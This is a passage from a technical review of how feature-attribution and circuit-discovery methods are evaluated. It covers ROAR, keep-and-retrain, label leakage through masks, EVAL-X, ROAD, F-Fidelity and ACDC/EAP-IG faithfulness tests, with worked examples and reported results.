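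A negative attribution score can be correct. A classifier's last step turns raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a feature raises the raw score for "kite" by 0.5 and that of its main rival, "parachute", by 1, the probability of "kite" can fall. Cai and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients often gives negative scores to pixels on the object itself. In one handwritten 7, the negative pixels formed a 1.

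They propose to fix this by ranking features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. Hooker and colleagues had already tried the equivalent by squaring the scores. Squaring improved all three basic methods, and with 90% of the pixels removed it improved Guided Backprop's result by 8.43 percentage points. The sign problem could therefore explain why the basic methods did worse than random removal, but it doesn't explain why the squared versions beat random removal only slightly.

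### Keeping the top features instead

Cai and colleagues prefer the reverse test, keep-and-retrain, which keeps only the top-scoring pixels, replaces the rest and retrains the classifier. Higher accuracy then indicates a better explanation method. They argue that a method shouldn't have to find every pixel that carries information about the class, because a classifier needn't use all of them and an explanation should cover only those it does use.

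They ran both tests on three small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL10 (photographs), each with ten classes. Cai and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent, after replacing 90% of the pixels:

| Test and dataset | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove top pixels (low is good), MNIST | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| Remove top pixels (low is good), CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
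| Remove top pixels (low is good), STL10 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| Keep top pixels (high is good), MNIST | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| Keep top pixels (high is good), CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| Keep top pixels (high is good), STL10 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

All three methods do worse than the random baseline in the removal test and better than it in the keep test. The keep test also ranks Integrated Gradients first and the plain gradient last. Cai and colleagues expected this order from theory, and they treat the agreement as evidence that the keep test works.

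This reasoning assumes that the theory is right about which method explains these networks best, but researchers run the test to find that out. Integrated Gradients also uses the same baseline as the test, which could have raised its score. When Integrated Gradients did badly on the ImageNet transformer, Cai and colleagues concluded that the method had failed, and kept the test. They have separate reasons for this, such as images where Integrated Gradients gives high scores to uninformative regions. But agreement with the expected order can't validate the test if researchers set that order aside when the test disagrees.

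Hooker and colleagues had also tried keep-and-retrain but called it a poor discriminator because most methods got similar scores. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison was unfair because it mixed methods that have negative scores with methods that don't, which made the removal test look more discriminating than it is. Hooker and colleagues' figures allow a direct comparison on ImageNet, because removing the top 90% is the same as keeping the bottom 10%.

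| Ranking | Accuracy with top 10% kept | Accuracy with bottom 10% kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 | 0.07 |
| Edge filter | 65.79 | 65.94 | −0.15 |
| Gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 | 2.18 |
| Guided Backprop | 71.03 | 70.38 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.25 | 11.09 | 52.16 |

The two tests rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. Guided Backprop is best when we keep its top pixels and worst when we remove them. SmoothGrad-Squared is far ahead in the removal test, but its top pixels are no more useful to a new classifier than random ones. The edge filter's top pixels are more useful than either, although the filter has no access to the classifier it is supposed to explain.

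The last column is what Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) call DiffROAR in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* A good ranking's top pixels should be more useful than its bottom ones. By this measure, the three basic methods are slightly better than random on ImageNet, a more modest conclusion than either test gives alone. Cai and colleagues also suggest reading the two tests together. On their own data, Integrated Gradients has the largest difference on CIFAR-10 and STL10 but the smallest on MNIST, where a new classifier did almost as well with the method's lowest-ranked pixels (97.0%) as with its highest-ranked ones (99.0%).

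Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient, which avoids the sign problem, and still found that gradients of ordinary networks could fail badly. Gradients of networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs did reasonably well. Retraining provides no known answer to compare with, so they built a dataset that does, BlockMNIST. Each image has a digit in one half, chosen at random, and a meaningless square in the other. Only the digit determines the class, yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves. This supports ROAR's low rating of plain gradients and suggests that some conflicts between ROAR and theory are not due to flaws in ROAR.

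### The same leak can help or hurt

Keep-and-retrain doesn't stop labels from leaking through the choice of features. It changes who benefits.

Suppose that every review in a dataset contains both "great" and "dull", and that half the reviews are positive, with nothing in the text to show which. No model can do better than 50%. Suppose also that when we explain each review's true label, the method ranks "great" first in positive reviews and "dull" first in negative ones. If we keep only the top word, it reveals the label, and a new model trained on the altered reviews can get 100%. If we remove the top word instead, positive reviews keep only "dull" and negative ones only "great", so a new model can learn that "dull" means positive and also get 100%. Because the choice of word leaks the label, the method gets a perfect score in the keep test and the worst possible score in ROAR.

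Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that methods that explain the true label can select a few features that predict it better than the whole input does. In their example, a hospital note says a patient "denies chest pain". An explanation that leaves out "denies" might make the patient's chance of readmission look like 80% when the full note implies 55%.

They also prove that a method that never sees the true label can't cause this on average. If it explains the classifier's own prediction, its choice of features depends only on the input, so it can't add information that the input lacks. This limits the leak, but the limit is often high. Cai and colleagues' MNIST classifier is right 99.04% of the time, so a selection of pixels that revealed only its prediction could score about 99%. Integrated Gradients scored 98.99%, which could have come from a leak or from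 choosing the right pixels, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

Madsen and colleagues point out that in a removal test, this kind of leak can make a method look worse than it is but never better. In a keep test the bias is reversed, so the leak can make a method look better than it is. The second bias is more serious if we are worried about tests that confirm wrong explanations.

Duplicate features are also a problem for the keep test. In the four-feature example, the correct ranking now gets 100%, but so does the ranking B, C, D, A, which puts the only feature the classifier ignores at the top.

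### Retraining less

Cai and colleagues try to keep the evaluated model closer to the original by fine-tuning it, which means training it further from its existing weights. One version fine-tunes the whole network on altered copies of 20% of the training images. The other uses 10% of the images and updates only the final layer, which converts the network's internal features into class scores. The other layers stay frozen, so they can't learn to use a duplicate that they previously ignored.

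Fine-tuning is also about 100 times faster than full retraining, because it uses a tenth of the images and a tenth of the usual passes through them. It requires explanations for far fewer images.

But this leaves more of the original problem in place. The table shows the percentage accuracy after replacing a random 90% of the pixels. Guessing would give about 10%.

| Dataset | Retrained from scratch | Whole network fine-tuned | Final layer fine-tuned |
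|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.6 | 56.0 | 32.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 42.2 | 19.1 |
| STL10 | 60.2 | 33.9 | 15.3 |

The images lose the same amount of information in each column, so the lower figures come from the network having adapted less to the blanks. When only the final layer adapts, unfamiliar inputs again cause much of the drop. No setting seems to avoid both faults, since any training that teaches a network to handle blanks also changes the network.

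The order of the methods in the keep test stayed the same after this change. For example, when only the final layer was retrained, Integrated Gradients scored 36.3% on STL10 and SmoothGrad scored 19.6%. Results were less favorable in the matching removal test, which ranks pixels by the size of their scores and also retrains only the final layer. With 90% of the pixels removed from CIFAR-10 images, all three methods did slightly worse than random. On ImageNet, a combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad clearly did best for both networks.

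### One copy for every method

ROAR and its variants all train a new classifier on images altered by the attribution method, so the classifier can adapt to patterns in the alterations, including the shapes of the removed regions. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid this by removing features at random during training, as Hase and colleagues did. They fine-tune one copy of the classifier on inputs with up to a fraction β of the features missing, then use that copy to evaluate every method. The explanations still come from the original classifier.

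The test must not remove more than the copy has learned to handle. If an input has n features and the explanation consists of the top s, the test removes a random share α of those s features, where

α = min(α₀, βn/s)

and α₀ is the share that the researcher would like to remove. For example, take an image with 1,000 pixels, an explanation of 400 pixels, α₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Removing half the explanation would mean 200 pixels, but the copy has seen at most 100 missing. The cap lowers α to 0.25, and the test removes 100 random pixels from the 400. It repeats this with different random choices and averages the loss of accuracy. A second score does the same with the pixels outside the explanation.

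To check the metric, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from an established method and replaced more and more of each with random noise. A good metric should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The table shows how well four removal tests recovered this order with a ResNet classifier, as a correlation from −1 (exactly backwards) to 1 (perfect). Their paper reports the same correlations with the opposite sign. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that also removes a random part of the explanation but doesn't fine-tune.

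| Dataset and starting explanation | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR gave better scores to the noisier Grad-CAM explanations on both datasets. F-Fidelity did best overall, but R-Fidelity matched it in three of four rows, which means that much of the improvement comes from removing less of the input and doing so at random. Fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100.

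In the tests that keep the top pixels, all four approaches recovered the order perfectly on these images. On two text datasets, even removal without retraining was nearly perfect. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler metric when a model handles missing inputs well, and suggest checking this by measuring the model's accuracy at several levels of random masking.

Their check is easier than the tasks researchers usually use a metric for. It assumes the starting explanation is good and tests whether the metric detects added noise. A metric could pass this check and still be unable to compare two clean explanations from different methods, or to detect one that is systematically wrong.

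F-Fidelity's copy starts from the classifier's own weights, but it is still a different model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids the copy by fine-tuning RoBERTa on masked text from the start, so the same model is used, explained and tested. This didn't lower performance on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked inputs were no longer out of distribution. Developers have to train their models this way in advance, so the approach can't help a researcher who has to explain an existing model as it is.

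## Can the shape of the removed region earn the score?

The choice of which words to keep can leak the label, as with the reviews that contained both "great" and "dull". A mask, the record of which parts of an input a test kept and which it removed, can leak the label even if the parts it keeps mean nothing. For example, an explainer could keep only the full stop in positive reviews and only the comma in negative ones. A model retrained on the remaining punctuation could then get every label right, even though the explainer had revealed nothing about how the classifier works.

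*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes what can go wrong when two networks train together. A selector chooses which words to keep, and a predictor guesses the label from those words. Training rewards correct guesses, so the pair can settle on any code that conveys the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) reports signs of this in a system trained on beer reviews. Reviews of a beer's appearance usually begin with its colour, and the paper suggests that the selector may have used some colour words to signal a positive label and others a negative one.

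### One pixel is enough

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show an extreme case in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They used L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together, on MNIST handwritten digits and let the selector keep only one pixel per image. The predictor still classified 96.0% of the images correctly, although the value of one pixel is not enough to identify a digit. The selector had classified the whole image and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it kept.

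Jethani and colleagues prove that training of this kind favours such codes. If the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises every feature kept, then the best solution keeps at most one feature per input.

A code can also let an explanation omit a feature that matters. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes an imaginary café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. Temperature always matters, because it determines which sales affect profit. But the selector can replace the temperature with zero on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that zero means "warm". The explanation then leaves out temperature on those days. In artificial data with a similar switch, L2X kept the switch feature for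 only 24% to 62% of inputs, depending on the dataset.

To prevent leakage, Ellinson and colleagues replace the temperature with one drawn at random from the data, so that the predictor can't easily distinguish real values from replacements. It could still detect an odd combination, such as a hot day with high sales of hot chocolate, but they found no leakage in their experiments.

### An evaluator that never sees the code

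Retraining can't expose these codes, because the new model learns them too. Jethani and colleagues therefore train their evaluator, EVAL-X, on masks that have nothing to do with the explanations:

1. For each training input, hide every feature with a probability of one half.
2. Train a model to predict the true label from the features that remain.
3. Give this model only the features that an explanation kept, and measure its accuracy.

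EVAL-X is trained on random masks, whose shape carries no information about the label, so it can learn only from the features' values. The table shows percentage accuracy on MNIST. INVASE is another method that trains its selector and predictor together, and REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
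| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

EVAL-X clearly catches L2X. REAL-X's high score is weaker evidence because the method and the test share an objective: REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X does, and then optimises its selector against that predictor. Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays, shown in random order. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method 2.29. These rankings are independent of the shared objective, but the radiologists judged whether the highlighted regions were enough for a diagnosis, and the network may have used something else.

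EVAL-X also has a problem with unfamiliar inputs. Random masking leaves about 392 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels visible, and almost never fewer than 330, so an image with only one visible pixel is out of distribution. This hardly matters for L2X, since one pixel's value can't identify a digit, but it could distort the scores of other very short explanations.

### Getting past EVAL-X

As described earlier, Hsia and colleagues fooled EVAL-X by highlighting the words most typical of the classifier's predicted label. That attack did poorly when it highlighted only one word, with EVAL-X's accuracy at 61.5%. Another of their attacks needs only one word. The attacker uses a copy of EVAL-X to test each word of the review separately, then highlights one that makes EVAL-X output the classifier's label. EVAL-X then agrees with the classifier on every review that contains such a word, so its accuracy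 matches the classifier's 92.5%.

An attacker without a copy of EVAL-X can train substitutes, because its training method is simple and uses the classifier's own training data. Hsia and colleagues trained four and combined their votes. The real EVAL-X then had an accuracy of 84.0% with one highlighted word and 91.0% with 100.

Random masks don't stop these attacks because the code no longer depends on position. "Superb" is evidence of a positive review, and EVAL-X correctly treats it that way. The explanation is misleading because the attacker already had the classifier's answer, picked a word that supported it and left out any that didn't.

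Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding by whether the choice of features predicts the label beyond what their values do. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, derive an exact condition for avoiding this and any similar leak about the hidden features. The probability of making a selection may depend only on the values of the features in that selection. They give an example with two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a label equal to their sum:

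| First feature | Second feature | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First feature is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Second feature is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second feature is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Each display occurs with only one label, so a model trained on these displays gets 100%, even though the selector shows just three of the eight values. A perfect version of EVAL-X would get only 37.5%, with ties broken at random. Given only that the first feature is 1, labels 1 and 2 are equally likely. Given no features, it would predict 1, the most likely label, which is wrong here.

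Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a selector that provably meets their condition. It reveals features in steps, bases each choice only on the values already revealed, and can't undo a choice. This is useful for building new systems, but it doesn't help much with existing attribution methods, nearly all of which process the whole input before ranking features. The condition also rules out some reasonable explanations. Suppose an explanation for the toy classifier that detects "great" or "superb" highlights "great" if it is present and "superb" otherwise. Highlighting "superb" then reveals that "great" is absent, which counts as a leak.

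### How much information is in the mask?

Ordinary attribution methods don't train a selector to send signals, but their masks can still reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, split the information available to a retrained classifier into three parts. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. Then

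I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

I(x′; C) is the mutual information between the altered image and the class, which limits how accurate the retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is what the image reveals about the class when the mask is already known, and this is what the test should measure. The second is what the mask reveals about the class by itself. The third, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is what the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If the gaps are easy to see, the image already reveals the mask, so the mitigator is zero and does not offset the second term.

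Suppose a classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, with both equally likely. A good explanation highlights the object, and the test removes it. The remaining background contains no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The mask's position gives the side, so the second term is 1 bit. If the test paints the gap grey, the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit. The retrained classifier uses the grey patch's position to get 100% accuracy, which gives the correct explanation the worst possible ROAR score. If the test instead fills the gap so well that it can't be detected, the third term is 1 bit and the total is 0, as it should be.

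Rong and colleagues measured how much the masks reveal about the class by training a CIFAR-10 classifier on the masks alone, without any pixel values. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full photographs. A good explanation of an aeroplane may well have the shape of an aeroplane, so this result doesn't mean the explanations were bad. But the shape was also easy to recover from the altered images. When the test filled the gaps with the average colour, a small network could tell which pixels were missing with almost no errors.

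The leak could explain some contradictory rankings. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients, the SmoothGrad version did worst when the test removed the most important pixels first and best when it removed the least important first. This pattern fits a leak, which hurts a method when the test removes its top pixels and helps when the test keeps them.

### ROAD

Rong and colleagues' alternative to ROAR, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the gaps harder to see. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

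missing pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

The weights add up to 1. Any neighbour that is also missing has its own equation, and the program solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise, so that a classifier can't recognise the filled pixels by how exactly they fit their surroundings.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of filling and measured the correlation between the rankings from different tests. A correlation of 1 means two tests gave the same ranking.

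| Tests compared | Gaps filled with average colour | Gaps filled by ROAD's method |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD skips retraining because it made little difference to the rankings with the new filling. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR. ROAD also tests the original classifier, so it avoids ROAR's problem of evaluating a different model.

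We should expect better agreement if a leak was making the two removal orders disagree. But tests can also agree because they share a bias, and all of these tests fill the removed region in the same way. ROAD is also open to the objection that Cai and colleagues raise against tests that depart from a method's own baseline.

Researchers still use ROAD as a check against leaks. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, the new method scored best on one of three ImageNet classifiers when the most important pixels were removed first, and trailed a rival by about 0.001 to 0.003 on the other two. Changing the random seed moved the scores by a similar amount, so the test doesn't clearly separate the two methods on those two classifiers.

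### Blurring the explanation

The shape of a mask can also raise a method's score, even when the mask reveals nothing about the class. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Blurring an attribution map without looking at the model again therefore can't add information about the model, so any improvement in the score can't come from such information.

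They prove with a two-bit example that ROAR can give a map a higher score for losing all such information. Each input consists of two independent random bits, and the label equals the first bit. The explanation ranks the first bit higher for half of the models, with scores of (2, 1), and the second bit higher for the other half, with scores of (1, 2). ROAR removes the top-ranked bit and retrains.

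| Scores | Bit removed | Accuracy after retraining (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | First | 50% |
| (1, 2) | Second | 100% |
| Either, after processing | First | 50% |

The average accuracy before processing is 75%. The processing step adds the two scores and gives the total, 3, to the first bit and slightly less to the second. The resulting map is the same for every model, so it contains no information about any of them, yet the average accuracy falls to 50%, which is an improvement under ROAR. This is because the map happens to give its higher score to the only bit that carries information about the label.

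Song and colleagues then processed real attribution maps in two ways, either applying a Gaussian blur or replacing each score with the highest score among its immediate neighbours. They tried this on nine kinds of map, including some baselines, with three datasets and three removal levels, for 81 comparisons in all.

| Test | Improved by Gaussian blur | Improved by taking the highest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
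| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

The pattern is consistent, though the counts include small improvements, and the 81 comparisons aren't independent of one another.

These improvements may have been deserved, because processing can discard information and still produce a more accurate ranking. Averaging several noisy measurements discards information, but the average is usually closer to the truth than a single measurement. Gradient maps are noisy, so a blurred map might show more accurately which region the model relied on. Squaring the scores, which helped so much in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, also adds no information about the model and discards the sign. The theorem rules out one explanation for the better scores, but it doesn't establish whether they come from less noise or from a bias towards smooth masks.

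### Random blocks and random pixels

Song and colleagues provide better evidence for the bias. They ran ROAR on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, with two baselines that use no information about the model. One removes pixels scattered at random, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area.

| Share of image removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random block |
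|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7556 | 0.6586 |
| 30% | 0.7269 | 0.4384 |
| 50% | 0.7099 | 0.2815 |
| 70% | 0.6772 | 0.1705 |
| 90% | 0.6195 | 0.0533 |

With 90% of the pixels removed, the block looks like an excellent explanation and the scattered pixels a poor one, because a retrained classifier can still recognize the bird from the pixels left between scattered gaps, whereas a large block can cover the bird completely.

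Song and colleagues distinguish this effect from mask leakage, and Rong and colleagues' formula shows why. A random mask is independent of the class, so the second term is zero. If the gaps are visible, the third term is zero too. The whole difference between blocks and pixels is then in the first term, which the test is supposed to measure, so hiding the gaps better doesn't remove that difference. ROAD might even increase it, because ROAD estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours, which works well for an isolated pixel but badly in the middle of a large gap.

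Real attribution methods also differ in how smooth their masks are. Song and colleagues measured this by total variation, which is low when neighbouring parts of a mask are similar. Even without added blurring, a linear fit to total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. This is a correlation across a handful of methods that also differ in other ways, but it makes a lead over random pixels hard to interpret. Hooker and colleagues compared SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad with random pixels and an edge filter, so we can't tell from their results how much of those methods' large lead came from removing clumps. A fairer baseline would remove random regions as clumped as the method's own. Song and colleagues recommend at least reporting total variation alongside the scores.

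### Keeping more words

The soft metrics discussed earlier have a similar problem on text, because the size of a method's scores determines how many words the test keeps or removes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) measured the effect on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. Its version of the metrics keeps or removes whole words and rescales sufficiency so that higher values are better.

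| Explanation | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM (their own method) | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

In Huang and Chan's comparison, random scores beat every established method on sufficiency, apparently because they kept about four times as many words as the gradient methods. Huang and Chan think comprehensiveness has the same bias, but the evidence is weaker, because random scores removed about 80 words in that test and did no better than methods that removed about 20.

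Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, π. It raises each score sᵢ to a power α, chosen separately for each explanation so that

(1/m) × the sum of sᵢ^α over all m words = π

Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 2.4 words on average and the second only 1.64. With π = 0.6, the first method's scores stay as they are (α = 1), and the second's become their square roots (α = 0.5). The two sets of scores are now identical, so they get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

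With the correction, random scores ranked last on average sufficiency across five datasets for both Llama and Mistral, another open model. On comprehensiveness, they still did better than three of the eight attribution methods with one model and two with the other. Grad-ELLM ranked first on comprehensiveness with both models. Huang and Chan acknowledge that they designed it to produce the kind of graded scores that suit soft metrics, and that it may do less well on tests that depend mainly on the order of the top few words. The corrected metrics also still set word embeddings to zero, so the inputs remain unlike ordinary text.

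## What is shared when a circuit is found and tested by patching?

Automated circuit discovery is a search for a good mask over a network's edges, and it usually relies on patching, the same operation used in the test that follows. The search and the test both start from pairs of prompts. In the Mary-and-John task, the clean prompt ends "John gave a bottle of milk to". The corrupted prompt changes that "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", so that neither Mary nor John is the obvious answer. To patch an edge, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but gives that edge its activation from the corrupted prompt.

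### Three ways to search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated a search that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, works as follows:

1. Start with the whole network as the circuit.
2. Starting at the output and working backwards, patch one edge.
3. Measure how far the circuit's predictions now are from the full model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
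4. If the distance has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge patched for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Continue until every edge has had its turn. The unpatched edges are the circuit.

GPT-2 small completes prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

ACDC has to run the model once for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every edge at once. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, improved it by borrowing from Integrated Gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, scores the edge from component u to component v as

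(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) × (1/m) × the sum, for k = 1 to m, of ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂zᵥ

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and z and z′ are the embeddings of those prompts. L is a loss, such as the negative of the logit difference. The sum averages the gradient at v's input over m blends of the two prompts (Hanna and colleagues used five). The circuit consists of the edges with the largest absolute scores.

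A third approach learns the mask directly. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) freezes the model's weights and trains a number between 0 (patched) and 1 (kept) for each edge, then rounds these numbers to get a circuit. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) first uses EAP to discard weak edges, then trains the mask to minimise the circuit's distance from the full model within a size limit.

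To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues patch every edge outside it and calculate

faithfulness = (p − b′) ÷ (b − b′)

where p is the circuit's performance, and b and b′ are the full model's performance on the clean and corrupted prompts. ACDC and the learned masks have already patched the excluded edges together and measured the result. EAP-IG has estimated the effect of patching each one. Researchers often use new prompts for the test, as Conmy and colleagues did, but these normally have the same form and the same kind of corruption.

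### A graph in which the search has to succeed

Suppose three edges, A, B and C, lead to a model's output, which is

min(1, A + B) + 0.02 × C

Each edge carries 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so the full model outputs 1.02 on the first and 0 on the second. We run ACDC with τ = 0.05, using the absolute difference in output as the distance.

| Edge patched | Output | Distance from full model | Decision |
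|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.02 | 0 | Drop |
| B | 0.02 | 1 | Keep |
| C | 1.00 | 0.02 | Drop |

The circuit is B alone, with a faithfulness of 1 ÷ 1.02, or 98%. If we test B before A, the circuit is A alone, with the same score. Conmy and colleagues found in one of their experiments that the order can matter in practice too.

We could have predicted a good score without knowing how the model works. Each dropped edge adds less than 0.05 to the distance, and there are only three edges, so the final distance must be below 0.15 and faithfulness above 85%. In GPT-2 small, the same argument gives a limit of 32,000 × τ, which is usually too loose to guarantee a good score. But researchers can try many values of τ and choose one that gives a faithful circuit.

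Gradient methods offer no such guarantee. These are the scores for the three edges:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one edge at a time | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, with many steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The first two methods rank C highest because A and B can each compensate for the other. A circuit containing only C has a faithfulness of 2%. EAP-IG does better because A and B both still affect the output halfway between the corrupted and clean prompts.

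Real EAP circuits fail too. On subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. Rai and colleagues used EAP to find circuits for two word orders of the Mary-and-John task, each with 5% of GPT-2 small's edges. On prompts with the word order used to find them, the circuits scored −0.12 and 0.12. A faithfulness test can therefore provide real evidence about a circuit chosen by edge scores. The test provides less evidence if the researcher enlarges the circuit until it passes, because the circuit was then selected for reaching a score of 85%.

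*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) took the overlap furthest by training an agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small, with a reward based on the circuit's faithfulness and small size. Khadka recognised that such a circuit might be an artefact of the reward and added other checks. In one of them, the circuits for six behaviours that the agent hadn't trained on contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier researchers had identified.

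This check is more independent because people had found those components without using the reward, although they too relied heavily on patching. It is also fairly easy to pass, since the circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, which could be enough to include most of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads.

### Which criteria does the search already meet?

Wang and colleagues judged their Mary-and-John circuit by three criteria. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit.

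- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of parts of the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage.
- **Minimality:** for every part v of the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's performance substantially.

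Here is how three circuits from the small graph do. The last column gives the minimality score of the circuit's least important edge.

| Circuit | Faithfulness gap (low is good) | Largest completeness gap (low is good) | Lowest minimality score (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.02 | 1.02 | 1 |
| A, B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

ACDC's circuit, B, does well on faithfulness and minimality. The search directly limits the faithfulness gap and nearly guarantees minimality, since it keeps an edge only if patching it increased the distance by at least τ at that point in the search (removing other edges later can change this). But B fails completeness. When we remove B from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's output falls to 0, while the model still gets 1.02 from A and C.

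Searching for a faithful circuit tests only the case where K is empty. Completeness covers every subset K of the circuit, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search for the most damaging subset. The first two methods found only small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference, so their circuit is missing something important.

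Hanna and colleagues consider completeness demanding to test and say it is unclear which ablations are sensible. Patching in the other direction helps with some omissions. If we start with every edge corrupted and restore one at a time, restoring either A or B alone brings the small graph's output to 1, so we find both. Chen and colleagues prove that this reverse search recovers complete OR gates but not complete AND gates, and that the usual search does the opposite. Running both searches therefore exposes mistakes that either alone would miss.

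Searches also tend to miss parts that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has "Negative Name Mover Heads", which lower the score of the name the other heads copy. ACDC didn't recover them when it optimised the logit difference, and it recovered them only at very small thresholds when it minimised KL divergence.

### When other parts take over

Necessity tests have a different problem, which is that they can make a part look less important than it is. For example, if head A writes 1 to the output and head B writes whatever is missing, B normally writes 0. When we ablate A, B writes 1 and the output stays the same, so the test finds no effect for A even though A normally produces the whole output.

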